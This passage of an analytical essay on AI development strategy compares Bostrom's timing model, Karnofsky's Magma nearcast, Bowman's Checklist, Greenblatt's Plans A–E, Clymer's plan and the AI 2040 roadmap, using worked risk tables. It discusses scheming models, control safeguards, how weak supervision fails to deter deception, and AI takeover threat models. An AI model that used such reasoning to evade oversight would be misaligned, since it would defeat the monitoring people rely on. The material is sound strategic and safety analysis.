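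Leaving out future people matters even more. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the case above, with a 20 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from nearly 19 percent to about 6 percent.

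The same reader pointed out that, in the simple model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, and anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that the simple model only shows when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it omits. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting a technology go ahead. That reply means he has not endorsed such a deal, but it also means that the 97 percent figure should not guide anyone's decision.

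In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper allows Bostrom to recommend haste while disowning the recommendation as a mere calculation. He argues that real people care about what happens after they die, and that most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom defends his approach by arguing that governments in practice give much more weight to living citizens than to possible people in the far future, and that philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

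The criticism about consent is the hardest to answer, since a company that launches would be imposing the risk on eight billion people without their consent. But the critics and Bostrom disagree mostly about delays of years or decades, while a company acting alone can usually choose only among delays of months. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Government bans worry him more, because they could push the work into military programs or less careful countries, or become permanent.

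### A worked example of a leader's delay

The following numbers are illustrative. A company has a powerful model and could launch it now, or wait *m* months while it works on safety. The total risk of catastrophe is

*R*(*m*) = (1 − *h*) × *p* + *h* × *q*

- *p* = 0.30 × e^(−*m*/6) is the risk if the company launches first. It starts at 30 percent and shrinks by about 15 percent of its current value each month.
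- *h* = *m*/12 is the chance that a rival has launched by then, which reaches certainty after a year.
- *q* = 0.40 is the risk if the rival launches first.

With no delay, the total risk is 30 percent. It falls to a minimum of about 23.5 percent at 3.5 months, returns to 30 percent after a little more than eight months, and reaches 40 percent after a year. At the start, safety work removes 5 points of risk a month, while the growing chance of being overtaken by a more dangerous rival adds only 0.8. By 3.5 months, both rates are about 2 points a month, so further delay no longer reduces the total risk. The exact length of the delay is not critical, since any delay between 2.5 and 5 months keeps the risk within a point of the minimum.

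The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Best delay (months) | Total risk at that delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 23.5% |
| Shared safety methods cut the rival's risk to 25% | 5.5 | 18.0% |
| The rival's risk is 60% | 1.8 | 27.9% |
| Holding the model adds 1 point of theft and misuse risk a month | 2.4 | 26.5% |
| The rival is certain to arrive within 24 months | 6.5 | 18.2% |
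| The rival is certain to arrive within 3 months | 0.4 | 29.7% |
| Safety work is twice as fast | 3.2 | 18.2% |
| Safety work is half as fast | 3.2 | 27.5% |
| The company's own risk starts at 10% | 0 | 10.0% |

The lead has the largest effect on how long to wait. The pace of safety work hardly changes the best delay but greatly changes what the delay achieves. The lowest attainable risk depends on the lead and the pace of safety work only through their ratio, so doubling either one gives 18.2 percent. A company whose rival is three months behind can wait less than two weeks and gains only 0.3 points. It would have to do safety work four times as fast to get back to 23.5 percent. Public test scores in late 2026 suggest that the leading companies' leads are about three months.

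Helping the rival to be safer is worth 5.5 points here, within a quarter of a point of the value of doubling the lead. Risk compensation could reduce that benefit, because a rival with safer methods may feel ready to launch sooner. But on these numbers the leader should still share, because sharing would do more harm than good only if the rival became certain to arrive within about three and a half months, instead of 12.

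Ordinary deaths dominate Bostrom's calculation but matter little over a few months. His death rate of 2.5 percent a year is about 0.2 percentage points a month, while the risk from being overtaken is 2 points a month at the point when the leader should stop waiting. If a company says it cannot delay for a few months because people are dying, competition is probably the larger reason.

### Errors that the formulas hide

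The example treats the company's own risk as known, but in practice the company has to estimate it, with money and pride at stake. Under the example's other assumptions, launching immediately is best whenever the company's starting risk is less than a third of its rival's. A company that thinks well of itself and badly of its competitors can easily believe its risk is that low by comparison. If it believes its risk is 10 percent when it is really 30 percent, it launches immediately and loses the whole benefit of waiting.

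Here, overestimating the risk does less harm than underestimating it. If a company's true risk is 30 percent but it estimates 15 percent, it waits about two weeks, and the real total risk is 28 percent. If it estimates 60 percent, it waits more than six months, and the total is about 26 percent. The lowest possible total is 23.5 percent. The greater harm from underestimating is a reason to have outsiders make the estimate, or at least check it.

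The formula also keeps the rival's behavior fixed. Suppose the leader announces a delay of 3.5 months, and the rival responds by putting all its resources into catching up, so that it is certain to arrive within six months instead of 12. If the leader keeps to its plan, the total risk is 30.3 percent, slightly higher than if it had not waited. The rival could instead slow down, since it has less to fear from a leader that is not rushing. Which response is more likely depends on enmity and on whether the rival believes the leader, and no formula can determine either.

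The example and the race models all assume that the first launch settles the outcome. But the case for hurrying is stronger if a safe first system can protect the world against later ones. If it can't stop a careless company from launching a dangerous system a month later, winning the race prevents much less harm. A system powerful enough to provide that protection, however, would also help anyone who wanted to seize control. Adding misalignment, misuse and human takeover together as one "risk" hides this trade-off.

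A real company can also learn while it waits. Bostrom models this with safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it fails, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the worked example, that difference determines whether to launch today or wait nearly two months. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

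## What did the first step-by-step plans advise?

A formula can suggest how long a leading developer should wait, but not what it should do in the meantime. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky tried to work that out step by step. As a grantmaker, he had often found that an action that helps under one theory of how AI will develop can do harm under another. For example, putting a careful company ahead helps if the main danger is that a careless one wins, but does harm if the main danger is the race itself.

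### Planning for a world like today's

Karnofsky's *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022) proposes a way to plan without first settling how the future will go. The planner assumes that transformative AI (AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology) arrives soon, from methods like today's, in a world that has otherwise changed little. They then ask what people should do in that situation. Karnofsky adapted the name from "nowcasting", in which election forecasters estimate who would win if people voted today.

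He considered an early arrival especially worth preparing for because it would leave people the least time to think once it began. Planners can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how the advice changes. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and thought the skill lay in judging which features are robust. For example, global temperatures over the coming decades are easier to predict than rain on a particular day a few weeks from now.

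His nearcast follows an imaginary company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Joshua Clymer's 2025 plan, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, also uses the name. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It trains its models by rewarding behavior that human judges approve of, on a wide variety of tasks, and it understands little of what goes on inside them. Karnofsky assumed that Magma could delay deployment by 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying something similar, either because it is far ahead or because its closest rivals are about as careful as it is.

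### Acting and holding back

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) says Magma faces both action risk and inaction risk. Action risk is the chance that Magma's own systems have goals nobody intended and take control. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma holds back and somebody less careful deploys a dangerous system.

He gave no figure for either. In principle, a company should deploy when holding back is riskier, but the facts needed to compare the risks are hard to establish and easy to judge in one's own favor, so he wanted a high bar for deploying on that basis.

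Unlike the racers in the formal models, Magma can use its AI to reduce both risks. Safe systems could fix security flaws before hostile ones exploit them. They could also do alignment research, which Magma would share with competitors, and help companies and governments check that others are keeping an agreement. Karnofsky did not think such systems had to share human values completely. Narrower properties might be easier to train, such as honesty, corrigibility (a willingness to let people correct or shut down the system) and legibility. If people ask a legible system for a better solar panel, it teaches them the engineering behind the design instead of giving them instructions that work for reasons nobody understands. He admitted that no known method clearly trains any of these three properties.

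### Magma's plan in three phases

The deployment problem is the question of when and how to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to building it. Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, adds a second imaginary actor, an international AI agency that tracks projects worldwide and tries to get dangerous ones censured or shut down. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty organization. He mostly imagines that governments would follow its advice because of its expert staff and good reputation, not because a law compelled them.

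**Phase 1** lasts until somebody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma works mainly on alignment. It tightens security against thieves and against its own models, in case they are misaligned. It looks for deals with rivals, from sharing information to merging, so neither side has to rush. It publishes evidence of how large the danger is. The agency monitors companies and rewards careful ones with endorsements, which might help them recruit staff or obtain computing power.

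Both should be selective about what they share. Findings that mainly make AI safer can go to almost everyone, while findings that speed up development should go only to cautious developers, if at all. Karnofsky conceded that much information does both.

**Phase 2** begins when Magma has a safe and powerful system but others may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma spreads its systems through the economy, offers security tools, searches for signs of dangerous AI elsewhere, and keeps improving its models so that safe systems stay ahead. The agency can now ask for more, and might require every system above a certain capability level to do as well on alignment tests as one trained with Magma's best methods.

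Karnofsky saw several ways this could fail. Methods that align one generation of AI may not align the next, and careless developers may outspend careful ones. Attack may be so much easier than defense that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe systems have several times the resources.

If so, he wanted the agency, with Magma's support, to urge governments to suppress dangerous AI development everywhere, if necessary by cyberattack or a credible threat of military force. A government that heard this from people it did not know might decide to build the most powerful AI first, so he advised companies to form relationships with governments early. He could also imagine Magma, as "a true last resort", deploying a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe because others were about to deploy something worse.

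**Phase 3** begins once the risk from misaligned AI is very low worldwide. The main danger then comes from people who use aligned AI to seize power. Karnofsky suggested that a company like Magma might help a beneficial coalition dominate world affairs, or that the agency might broker a compromise among governments.

This last phase is the least convincing. He assumed for the sake of the exercise that Magma and the agency both mean well and trust each other. Without that assumption, a company that chooses which coalition should dominate the world is uncomfortably close to carrying out a human takeover itself. He also discussed misuse only briefly, because he had little earlier work to draw on.

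### The race through a minefield

In a shorter essay, Karnofsky compared AI developers to people racing through a minefield. Everyone wants to be in front, but a single mine could endanger them all. A careful developer has to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower it, but slowly enough not to set off a mine. It can also warn the others of mines by testing AI systems for hidden dangers and publishing the results.

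A technical solution to alignment may not be enough. Karnofsky considered a case in which a safe system takes only 10 percent more effort to build than a dangerous one, and still found it nerve-racking because so many developers could skip the extra work. For example, if five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of doing the extra work, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one skips it.

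He did not expect markets to solve this. Customers pay for AI that is safe enough to use, but making it that safe may take different and much less work than removing a hidden risk of catastrophe. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down also have to design their agreement carefully, or it may break antitrust law.

### Two critics put numbers on Magma's chances

In a detailed response, forecaster Eli Lifland and researcher Charlotte Siegmann said the plan might put too much weight on Magma getting there first. As an alternative, they proposed that the leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI is best aligned, no matter who built it.

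They argue that alignment depends partly on luck. Suppose one company has a 10 percent chance of producing a fully aligned system and its rival has a 4 percent chance. After testing its system, the first company will more often than not conclude that its own chance is below 4 percent, and should then want the rival to go first. In a separate toy model, a company that puts a third more resources into alignment than its rival still has a 30 percent chance of finding that the rival's system is more likely to be aligned. The logic is good, but a company that followed it would have to give up the most valuable product in the world.

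They also disagreed about how easily training can discourage deception. Karnofsky had hoped that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception would do much to discourage it. Lifland and Siegmann replied that supervisors would also have to know how often they miss bad behavior, and to avoid punishing good behavior by mistake.

For example, suppose a system gains 1 point for any work that its supervisors accept, honest or not, and loses points when they judge the work deceptive. If they catch half of all deception, a penalty of 1 point cancels the gain from deceiving them. If they catch one case in 20, the penalty has to be 19 points. But with a penalty that large, the system does better by doing nothing if they wrongly punish its honest work more than one time in 20.

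Another part of Karnofsky's plan has AI systems argue against each other while a human judges. The critics doubted that this reliably leads to the truth, since human debates do not. Lifland was also skeptical about dividing hard problems into small steps that people can check. He thought a million mediocre chess players could not together beat a top grandmaster.

Their forecasts assume that Magma has at least six months to prepare. Each forecaster gave a range that they were 90 percent confident would contain their own estimate after a few months of full-time thought.

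| | Lifland | Siegmann |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI | 25% (10–50%) | 56% (42–78%) |
| Share of that chance lost if half the talent working on AI risk disappeared | 3% (0.5–10%) | 0.4% (0.1–2%) |
| The same loss in percentage points (calculated from the rows above) | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Much of the gap in the first row arises because Lifland and Siegmann set different requirements for success. Lifland believed that Magma would eventually need an AI that humanity could trust with full control of the future. He listed four routes to that goal and gave none of them more than a 10 percent chance. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that an AI that does what its operators intend would be enough. She put the chance of getting one without months of special effort at 10 to 60 percent. If that failed, she gave Magma a 50 to 90 percent chance with the help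 of advanced AI assistants and a 10 percent chance without them.

Neither Lifland nor Siegmann expected changes in effort to matter much. Lifland thought the result depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Siegmann thought the number of people working on alignment was either far too low or far too high for halving it to make a difference. These are rough guesses about the whole field, and they don't excuse any one company for doing less. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a change of 0.2 percentage points in its probability would change expected deaths by 16 million.

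### Bowman's checklist for a real company

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024. He wrote it for Anthropic or any developer in a similar position. It does not commit Anthropic to anything, and he expected most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points. He defines transformative AI as a system that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research, and he thought it would probably arrive this decade if it is possible at all.

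His three chapters follow the abilities of the company's best models and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale on which more dangerous models require stronger safeguards.

**Chapter 1, preparation,** contains most of the work. The company has to align the first transformative systems well, though not perfectly. Bowman accepted some risk because the company would not trust these systems with its highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehavior before it became a global catastrophe. The company also builds monitoring and other safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model tries to cause it. Because the company needs revenue, he warned against safeguards that require so much expert attention that it could use the model only in-house.

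*The Checklist* includes a test for written safety rules, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing such dangers. To pass, the rules should keep another company that adopts them safe, or at least make any failure obvious, even if the person in charge of them there thinks the danger is nonsense. Bowman did not see how Anthropic's rules could pass without outside organizations to judge its safety cases. He wanted these organizations to be so widely trusted that avoiding them would look suspicious, and he called the lack of them the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly fix.

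The company must also protect its research secrets, which may be harder than protecting model weights. A valuable discovery can fit into a few sentences, and employees who leave will remember it. The company must also prepare to pause without knowing when it can resume. He thought planning ahead for the loss of income and morale could determine whether the company survived.

**Chapter 2**, which Bowman titles "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", begins when transformative AI arrives. AI systems do much of the safety research. The company tests its models constantly, because even a small advance may create a new danger. It releases a powerful model to the public if it has very good reason to trust its safeguards, and otherwise perhaps only to carefully vetted partners. By the end of the chapter, the company must have completely solved either the alignment of systems far more capable than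 people or a problem almost as hard, such as making those systems corrigible.

Bowman also made the welfare of AI systems a priority in this chapter, in case they turn out to have interests that deserve protection. One reader objected that expensive concessions to today's systems could leave Anthropic less competitive and so increase the larger risk.

**Chapter 3** lists no tasks. By this stage, the best models are broadly superhuman, events move too quickly for anyone to recover from major errors, and the company's main aim is to place the big decisions with institutions with democratic legitimacy. That is a better aim than Karnofsky's favored coalition, but Bowman did not explain how to achieve it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained more broadly that much of the plan amounts to doing the safety work properly, with no explanation of how.

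### Greenblatt's objection about theft

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thought *The Checklist* scheduled its strongest security too late. Bowman asked for early transformative AI to be protected against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. He put protection against the top-priority operations of the most advanced states later in chapter 2, as preparation for broadly superhuman models.

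Greenblatt wanted that stronger protection as soon as AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. Bowman's definition implies that AI will reach this threshold early, because if the first transformative systems can replace AI researchers, Greenblatt would expect them to speed up AI research at least tenfold. A state that stole one of these systems could use it to build the next, and the leading developer would lose its lead.

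The disagreement is partly about how much the stronger standard would disrupt a company's work. Bowman thought the weaker standard was roughly the most a company could do without heavily interfering with its own work. The stronger one would probably require air gaps (physically disconnecting computers from outside networks) and would severely restrict what most researchers could do. Greenblatt agreed that the disruption would be large, especially if done in a hurry, but he expected national security concerns to have shrunk the commercial business by then.

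Greenblatt has the better argument here. Bowman himself warned that chapter 2 may end abruptly, and a company that cannot predict when a period will end should not leave its most important security work until the end. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends similar timing, with developers protecting their critical AI software from outsiders, staff and AI systems once rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

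He also disagreed about where the plan should lead. He proposed pausing for several years once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and using that AI to help decide what to do next. He considered AI at that level much easier to keep safe. The American government and its allies would enforce the pause, though another reader doubted that the government could or would do this.

### What has happened to the assumptions

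No real company has Magma's long lead. This weakens phase 2 the most, because safe systems need time to spread before dangerous ones arrive. It also makes deals harder. Karnofsky had expected rivals to be more willing to bargain once one company was clearly going to win.

Nobody has created an agency like the one he imagined, with the standing to get dangerous projects shut down around the world.

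It is unclear whether the world will still look familiar when transformative AI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two paths. On the first, AI quietly speeds up its own development, and AGI arrives in a world much like the present. On the second, AI has already transformed the economy and become a far bigger political issue, and governments may struggle to keep up. Nearcasting suits only the first path. The evidence so far is mixed. AI has become a bigger economic and political issue, but much the same institutions are in charge as in 2022.

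Karnofsky was right that a company has to secure itself against its own models, as the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. He was also right to expect commercial pressure to work against caution.

Bowman's advice on release has held up well, and Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos is close to what he described. His forecast that transformative AI would probably arrive this decade is unresolved, since even the best models cannot yet replace every remote worker.

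*The Checklist* relies on a promise to pause that Anthropic has since dropped. Greenblatt had pointed out in 2024 that the company could easily amend its rules. He urged it to plan for the possibility that it could not meet a reasonable safety standard, by preparing either to destroy itself as a company or to follow a less safe backup plan.

That case now looks likely. Anthropic wrote on its alignment blog in 2025 that researchers would ideally understand alignment well enough to be confident when training had succeeded, but that they were unlikely to reach that point in time and even less likely to know if they had. Bowman's plan requires a complete solution before chapter 3, so a company that followed it without one would have to stop at the end of chapter 2.

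## What should a company do with a lead of only a few months?

Karnofsky's Magma had a lead of 6 to 24 months, but today's leading developer probably has about three. Several researchers have written plans for a lead that short. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticized *The Checklist*, has influenced many of them.

### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible situations by how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. Their willingness largely determines how much time researchers get for safety work before AI is powerful enough to take over.

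| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Chance of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, working together | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | None | 15% | 75% |

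In Plan D, the team has a little computing power and tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI before a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, the main remaining job is to build political will.

In a comment on the essay, Charbel Raphael multiplied the last two columns and added up the results, which gives a 38 percent overall chance of AI takeover. More than half of that risk arises in Plan D.

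These figures help explain why Greenblatt wants most effort to go into Plans C and D, and why he thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies matter so much. If persuading company leaders to use their lead for safety shifts 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, the overall risk falls by 2.5 points. Shifting 10 points from C to B lowers it by only 0.7 points, and from B to A by 0.6. But shifting 10 points from D to A would lower it by 3.8 points, so the case for focusing on Plans C and D assumes that such jumps are hard to bring about.

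Charbel Raphael doubted the figure for Plan B, because one to three years of American caution would help little if China caught up in the meantime. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. Doubling the risk in Plan B would add only 1.3 points to the total, but the same doubt applies to Plan C, in which a foreign rival could ignore the leader's pause.

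### Clymer's plan

Joshua Clymer, then also at Redwood Research, wrote *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* for a company in roughly the position of Plan C. His version of Magma is within a few months of the frontier, and its only aim is to reduce the risk of AI takeover and human takeover, even if that requires dangerous actions. Writing in early 2025, he assumed that AI could automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

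Under the plan, Magma changes course when AI makes its software research three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Until then, Magma scales about as fast as it can. It puts some resources into safety, but not enough to slow it down by more than about 5 percent.

Most of that safety effort goes into preparation, because Clymer thinks today's systems pose little extreme risk compared with later ones. He gives three priorities:

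- Warning the public and governments. Clymer complained that no AI company was clearly explaining how completely superhuman AI could overpower humanity.
- Getting ready to use AI for safety research. If AI makes this research ten times as fast for eight months, the company gets more than six years of progress. Clymer expects much of that to go to waste unless people have worked out beforehand how to judge the results.
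- Preparing extreme security. Some protections require new chip features and a trustworthy supply chain, and the company needs close help from government agencies to test them. None of this can wait until the last minute.

After the threshold, Magma aims for one of three outcomes. It can hand off its research to AI systems that are at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replace, though they don't have to be superintelligent. It can join a coordinated pause of more than about four months. Or it can give up its place in the race, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

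He would always choose the coordinated pause if it looked achievable. Otherwise, he thinks Magma should aim for handoff as long as it can stay near the front, and drop out if a rival is about to pull decisively ahead. He holds these last two rules only weakly.

### Is it wise to scale aggressively at first?

Clymer argues that a company should move fast at first and slow down later. Early on, slowing down gains little, because the systems can't yet do extreme harm and rivals would not follow, while speed brings revenue, influence, better AI labor and more relevant safety research. Slowing down becomes more worthwhile later, when the systems are dangerous and extra capability adds less. Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is similar.

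A company with a three-month lead has a good reason to limit any slowdown now to 5 percent, if it really will use that lead for safety at the end. Over three years, even a 5 percent slowdown would delay it by 1.8 months, which is more than half of the lead.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that a leading company will devote much of its human-level AI to alignment. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025), he points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small percentage of them to alignment. He expects companies to divide up human-level AI in the same way. The next company will be a few months behind at most, so the leader can keep using today's excuse that it has to stay competitive. He thinks a company that intends to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

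One reader replied that a company might not need to change its priorities. If it always spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment, its alignment workforce becomes more capable as its AI does. Safety research may also gain more from extra labor than capability research does, because it depends less on computing power. The reader agreed that more resources would still improve the odds, and that a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help enormously. This is a reasonable defense of using AI for safety research, but it does not support Clymer's plan, which justifies racing now by the promise of slowing down later.

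In early 2025, Clymer inferred from the lack of political will that slowing down would not slow anyone else. Companies have less reason to assume this today, because six have since signed a voluntary accord, though a weak one, and OpenAI's chief scientist has publicly favored steps to slow down. Speeding up can also make others hurry, as a rumor about Anthropic's chatbot did in 2022. Clymer lists this competitive pressure among the downsides of scaling but judges it to be small at this stage.

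Another weakness is the threefold threshold, which Clymer calls fairly arbitrary. A company that profits from racing would also decide for itself whether it had reached the threshold. Clymer's advice is safest for a company that says in advance how it will measure the threshold, lets outsiders check, and commits to what it will do after reaching it. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how easily a company can abandon such a commitment.

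### The *AI 2040* roadmap

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. *AI 2040* mainly proposes a deal between the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement, the alignment roadmap, covers the worse situation of Plan C. Greenblatt and his co-author describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

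The roadmap assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. It also assumes that the company's leaders will make large sacrifices to prevent AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but still lean toward pressing ahead. The roadmap has four phases.

*Preparation* is already under way. It lasts until AI more than triples the labor of AI researchers, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Before then, AI is too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research.

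The next phase is *mitigation and elicitation*, where elicitation means getting a model to do the best work it can. Scheming, in which a model hides its own goals and behaves well only to be trusted, becomes a serious concern in this phase. The company therefore needs control, meaning safeguards that hold even against a hostile model. Meanwhile, it uses its models to do safety research, and to gain time by showing governments the dangers and designing ways to verify agreements.

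Safety research probably won't keep pace with capability research. In one of the roadmap's estimates, the speedup in safety labor equals the speedup in capability labor raised to the power of 0.6, so when AI makes capability researchers 15 times as productive, it makes safety researchers only about five times as productive. If a company spent a fixed share of its effort on safety, its safety research would then fall behind, which counts against the reply to Dickens.

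The *pause* begins when the best model has just enough general ability to take over AI development and safety research, but people can't yet trust it to do so. The company stops scaling and spends most of its lead making the model trustworthy and good at the work. It then hands this work to AI systems and enters the *post-handoff* phase, in which the people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy because the AI systems make the plans.

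### Why pause at that point?

If the company pauses earlier, its AI contributes less, so each month of the lead produces less safety research. Researchers also have to study systems that are less like the ones they are worried about. If the company pauses later, its model is more likely to scheme, is harder to oversee, and has abilities the handoff did not require.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt adds that a weaker model does less damage if somebody steals it or uses it to grab power. He also expects even a barely sufficient model to work very fast. A year of human research takes 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times. The faster model's 17-day advantage matters little if people need several months to make the handoff safe.

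But a model that is capable enough and not yet extremely dangerous may never exist. Greenblatt worries that safety research might require an AI to learn from scarce evidence as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI that could do this might also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime and quickly become superhuman. He tentatively thinks that handoff won't require such learning ability, because AI can compensate in other ways.

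The company also has to save part of its lead for the AI systems, which will need time to make their own successors safe while staying ahead of rivals. Greenblatt guesses that they have a better than 90 percent chance of doing this with a lead of about a month if the handoff starts well. Much of the difficulty is in starting well. If the chance of a good start is 60 percent, and a bad start always ends in failure, the overall chance of success is only a little over 54 percent.

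A company with a three-month lead could therefore pause for about two months. In the earlier worked example, a company whose rival was certain to arrive within three months should have waited less than two weeks, but that example assumed that the rival could arrive on any day of the three months and that safety work went at an ordinary pace. The next table shows the length of the pause and the total risk of catastrophe when those two assumptions are changed and the example's other numbers stay the same.

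| Pace of safety work | Rival could arrive on any day within three months | Rival will arrive in exactly three months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 months, 29.7% | 2 months, 21.5% |
| Five times as fast | 0.9 months, 21.9% | 2 months, 5.7% |

The pauses in the middle column are the best available, while those on the right leave a month in reserve. On these numbers, knowing exactly when the rival will arrive helps about as much as making safety work five times as fast. Real companies hide their best models, so the leader will probably be closer to the middle column. The 5.7 percent is also optimistic, because it leaves out any harm the model does during the pause and assumes that AI's safety work is as sound as people's.

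### When to stop earlier or later

The roadmap allows a company with an unusually large lead to pause earlier, since it would still have time to pause again at the main threshold. Control failing before that threshold is another reason to stop early, although Greenblatt and his co-author would usually accept some risk of losing control to save time for the handoff.

Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. If a Chinese rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, it can't get far ahead of the leader. The leader then gives up almost nothing by slowing down, and American companies could slow to the pace that China would manage without stealing.

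There are also reasons to scale further before handing off. Control may still work on stronger models, and safety research may be limited by the AI's abilities rather than by how quickly people can understand its results. The company may be confident that it has a method to prevent scheming in stronger models. Or it may be aiming for something other than a handoff, such as copying human minds into computers so that people can work at AI speed. The roadmap very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and a massive effort, possibly costing trillions of dollars, so it is nearly hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

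Greenblatt and his co-author expect real companies to scale too far and hand off too late. Managers would keep people nominally in charge because it feels safer, until events moved too fast for those people to follow. The company would then have handed off to AIs without deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* helps explain how this could happen by distinguishing between handing off trust and handing off decisions. For example, an executive can approve every decision and still depend completely on AI advice that nobody can check.

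After a deliberate handoff, the leader's AI systems still have to deal with competitors. If making AI safe takes little extra effort, the systems can give everyone the method. If it takes a lot, competitors in a hurry will ignore the method, and the leader's systems will have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to regulate them, or stop them by sabotage.

### When a few months are not enough

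Greenblatt and his co-author warn that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their roadmap. They recommend the roadmap as the best use of limited time, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable.

The warning is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent risk of takeover that Greenblatt gave Plan C nine months earlier. He may have become more pessimistic, or his co-author may be more pessimistic than he is. The roadmap also covers leads as short as one month, while Plan C began at two. The warning and the estimate are both judgments, not calculations, and the gap between them shows how little anyone knows. One of the people behind *AI 2040* has also conceded that making AI good enough at philosophical questions may be very difficult, and wished that the team had thought about this more carefully.

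*What AI companies should do*, a plan that borrows heavily from Greenblatt, tells companies to assume that they will need 5 to 10 years after AGI to build AI they can safely defer to. No company has a lead anywhere near that long, so the plan recommends informing the American government and convincing it to stop everyone from building wildly superintelligent AI in the meantime. If the estimate of 5 to 10 years is right, a short lead is more useful for persuading governments than for finishing the research.

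Even improving security could use up a short lead. Under the same plan, companies should be able to introduce extreme security within about three months. The plan suggests reasonable upper limits of $10 billion to set it up, $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75 percent slowdown in research. A leader working at a quarter of its normal speed would lose a three-month lead in four months if its rival continued at full speed.

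### Letting a rival overtake

A company can also decide to stop scaling and let a competitor pass it. Clymer and the roadmap consider this option, which Greenblatt has called self-immolation. The company could stay open, move its staff and computing power to safety research, and offer the results to whoever was ahead. Giving up a fortune would also make its warnings more believable, since officials might otherwise suspect it of trying to slow the leader so that it could catch up.

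The best argument against giving up the lead is that the new leader may not use the methods it receives. Greenblatt and his co-author find this quite plausible, but they point out that it is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to stay in the race. They think a company is quite unlikely to give up its lead, because chief executives will push hard to stay in front. Even so, they think giving it up may look obviously right in hindsight, just as refusing to take part in an atrocity is right even if somebody else would carry it out.

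Clymer thinks a company should drop out only if it is falling behind. He argues that a company six months behind might have only a few months of influence left once a reckless leader is about to automate its research, so it should spend everything on safety while that influence lasts. A company still among the leaders can keep doing relevant research and gaining computing power, and it can drop out later.

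This rule limits what the company loses, but it also weakens the message the company sends by dropping out. One reader of Clymer's plan guessed there was a 15 percent chance that the important players would listen if OpenAI, as the leader, shut down after a dangerous incident and called for limits on training. The same reader thought they would ignore a trailing company that did this. The rule also gives every company near the front a reason to stay in the race. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level, so neither would drop out, and the race would go on until they agreed to stop together.

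### The plans side by side

The table compares these plans with the two earlier ones.

| Plan | Lead or time assumed | When to stop | What the time buys | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Magma | 6–24 months | Hold back deployment until systems are reliably aligned | Alignment research and deals with rivals | Safe AI spreads, then governments or a coalition settle who holds power |
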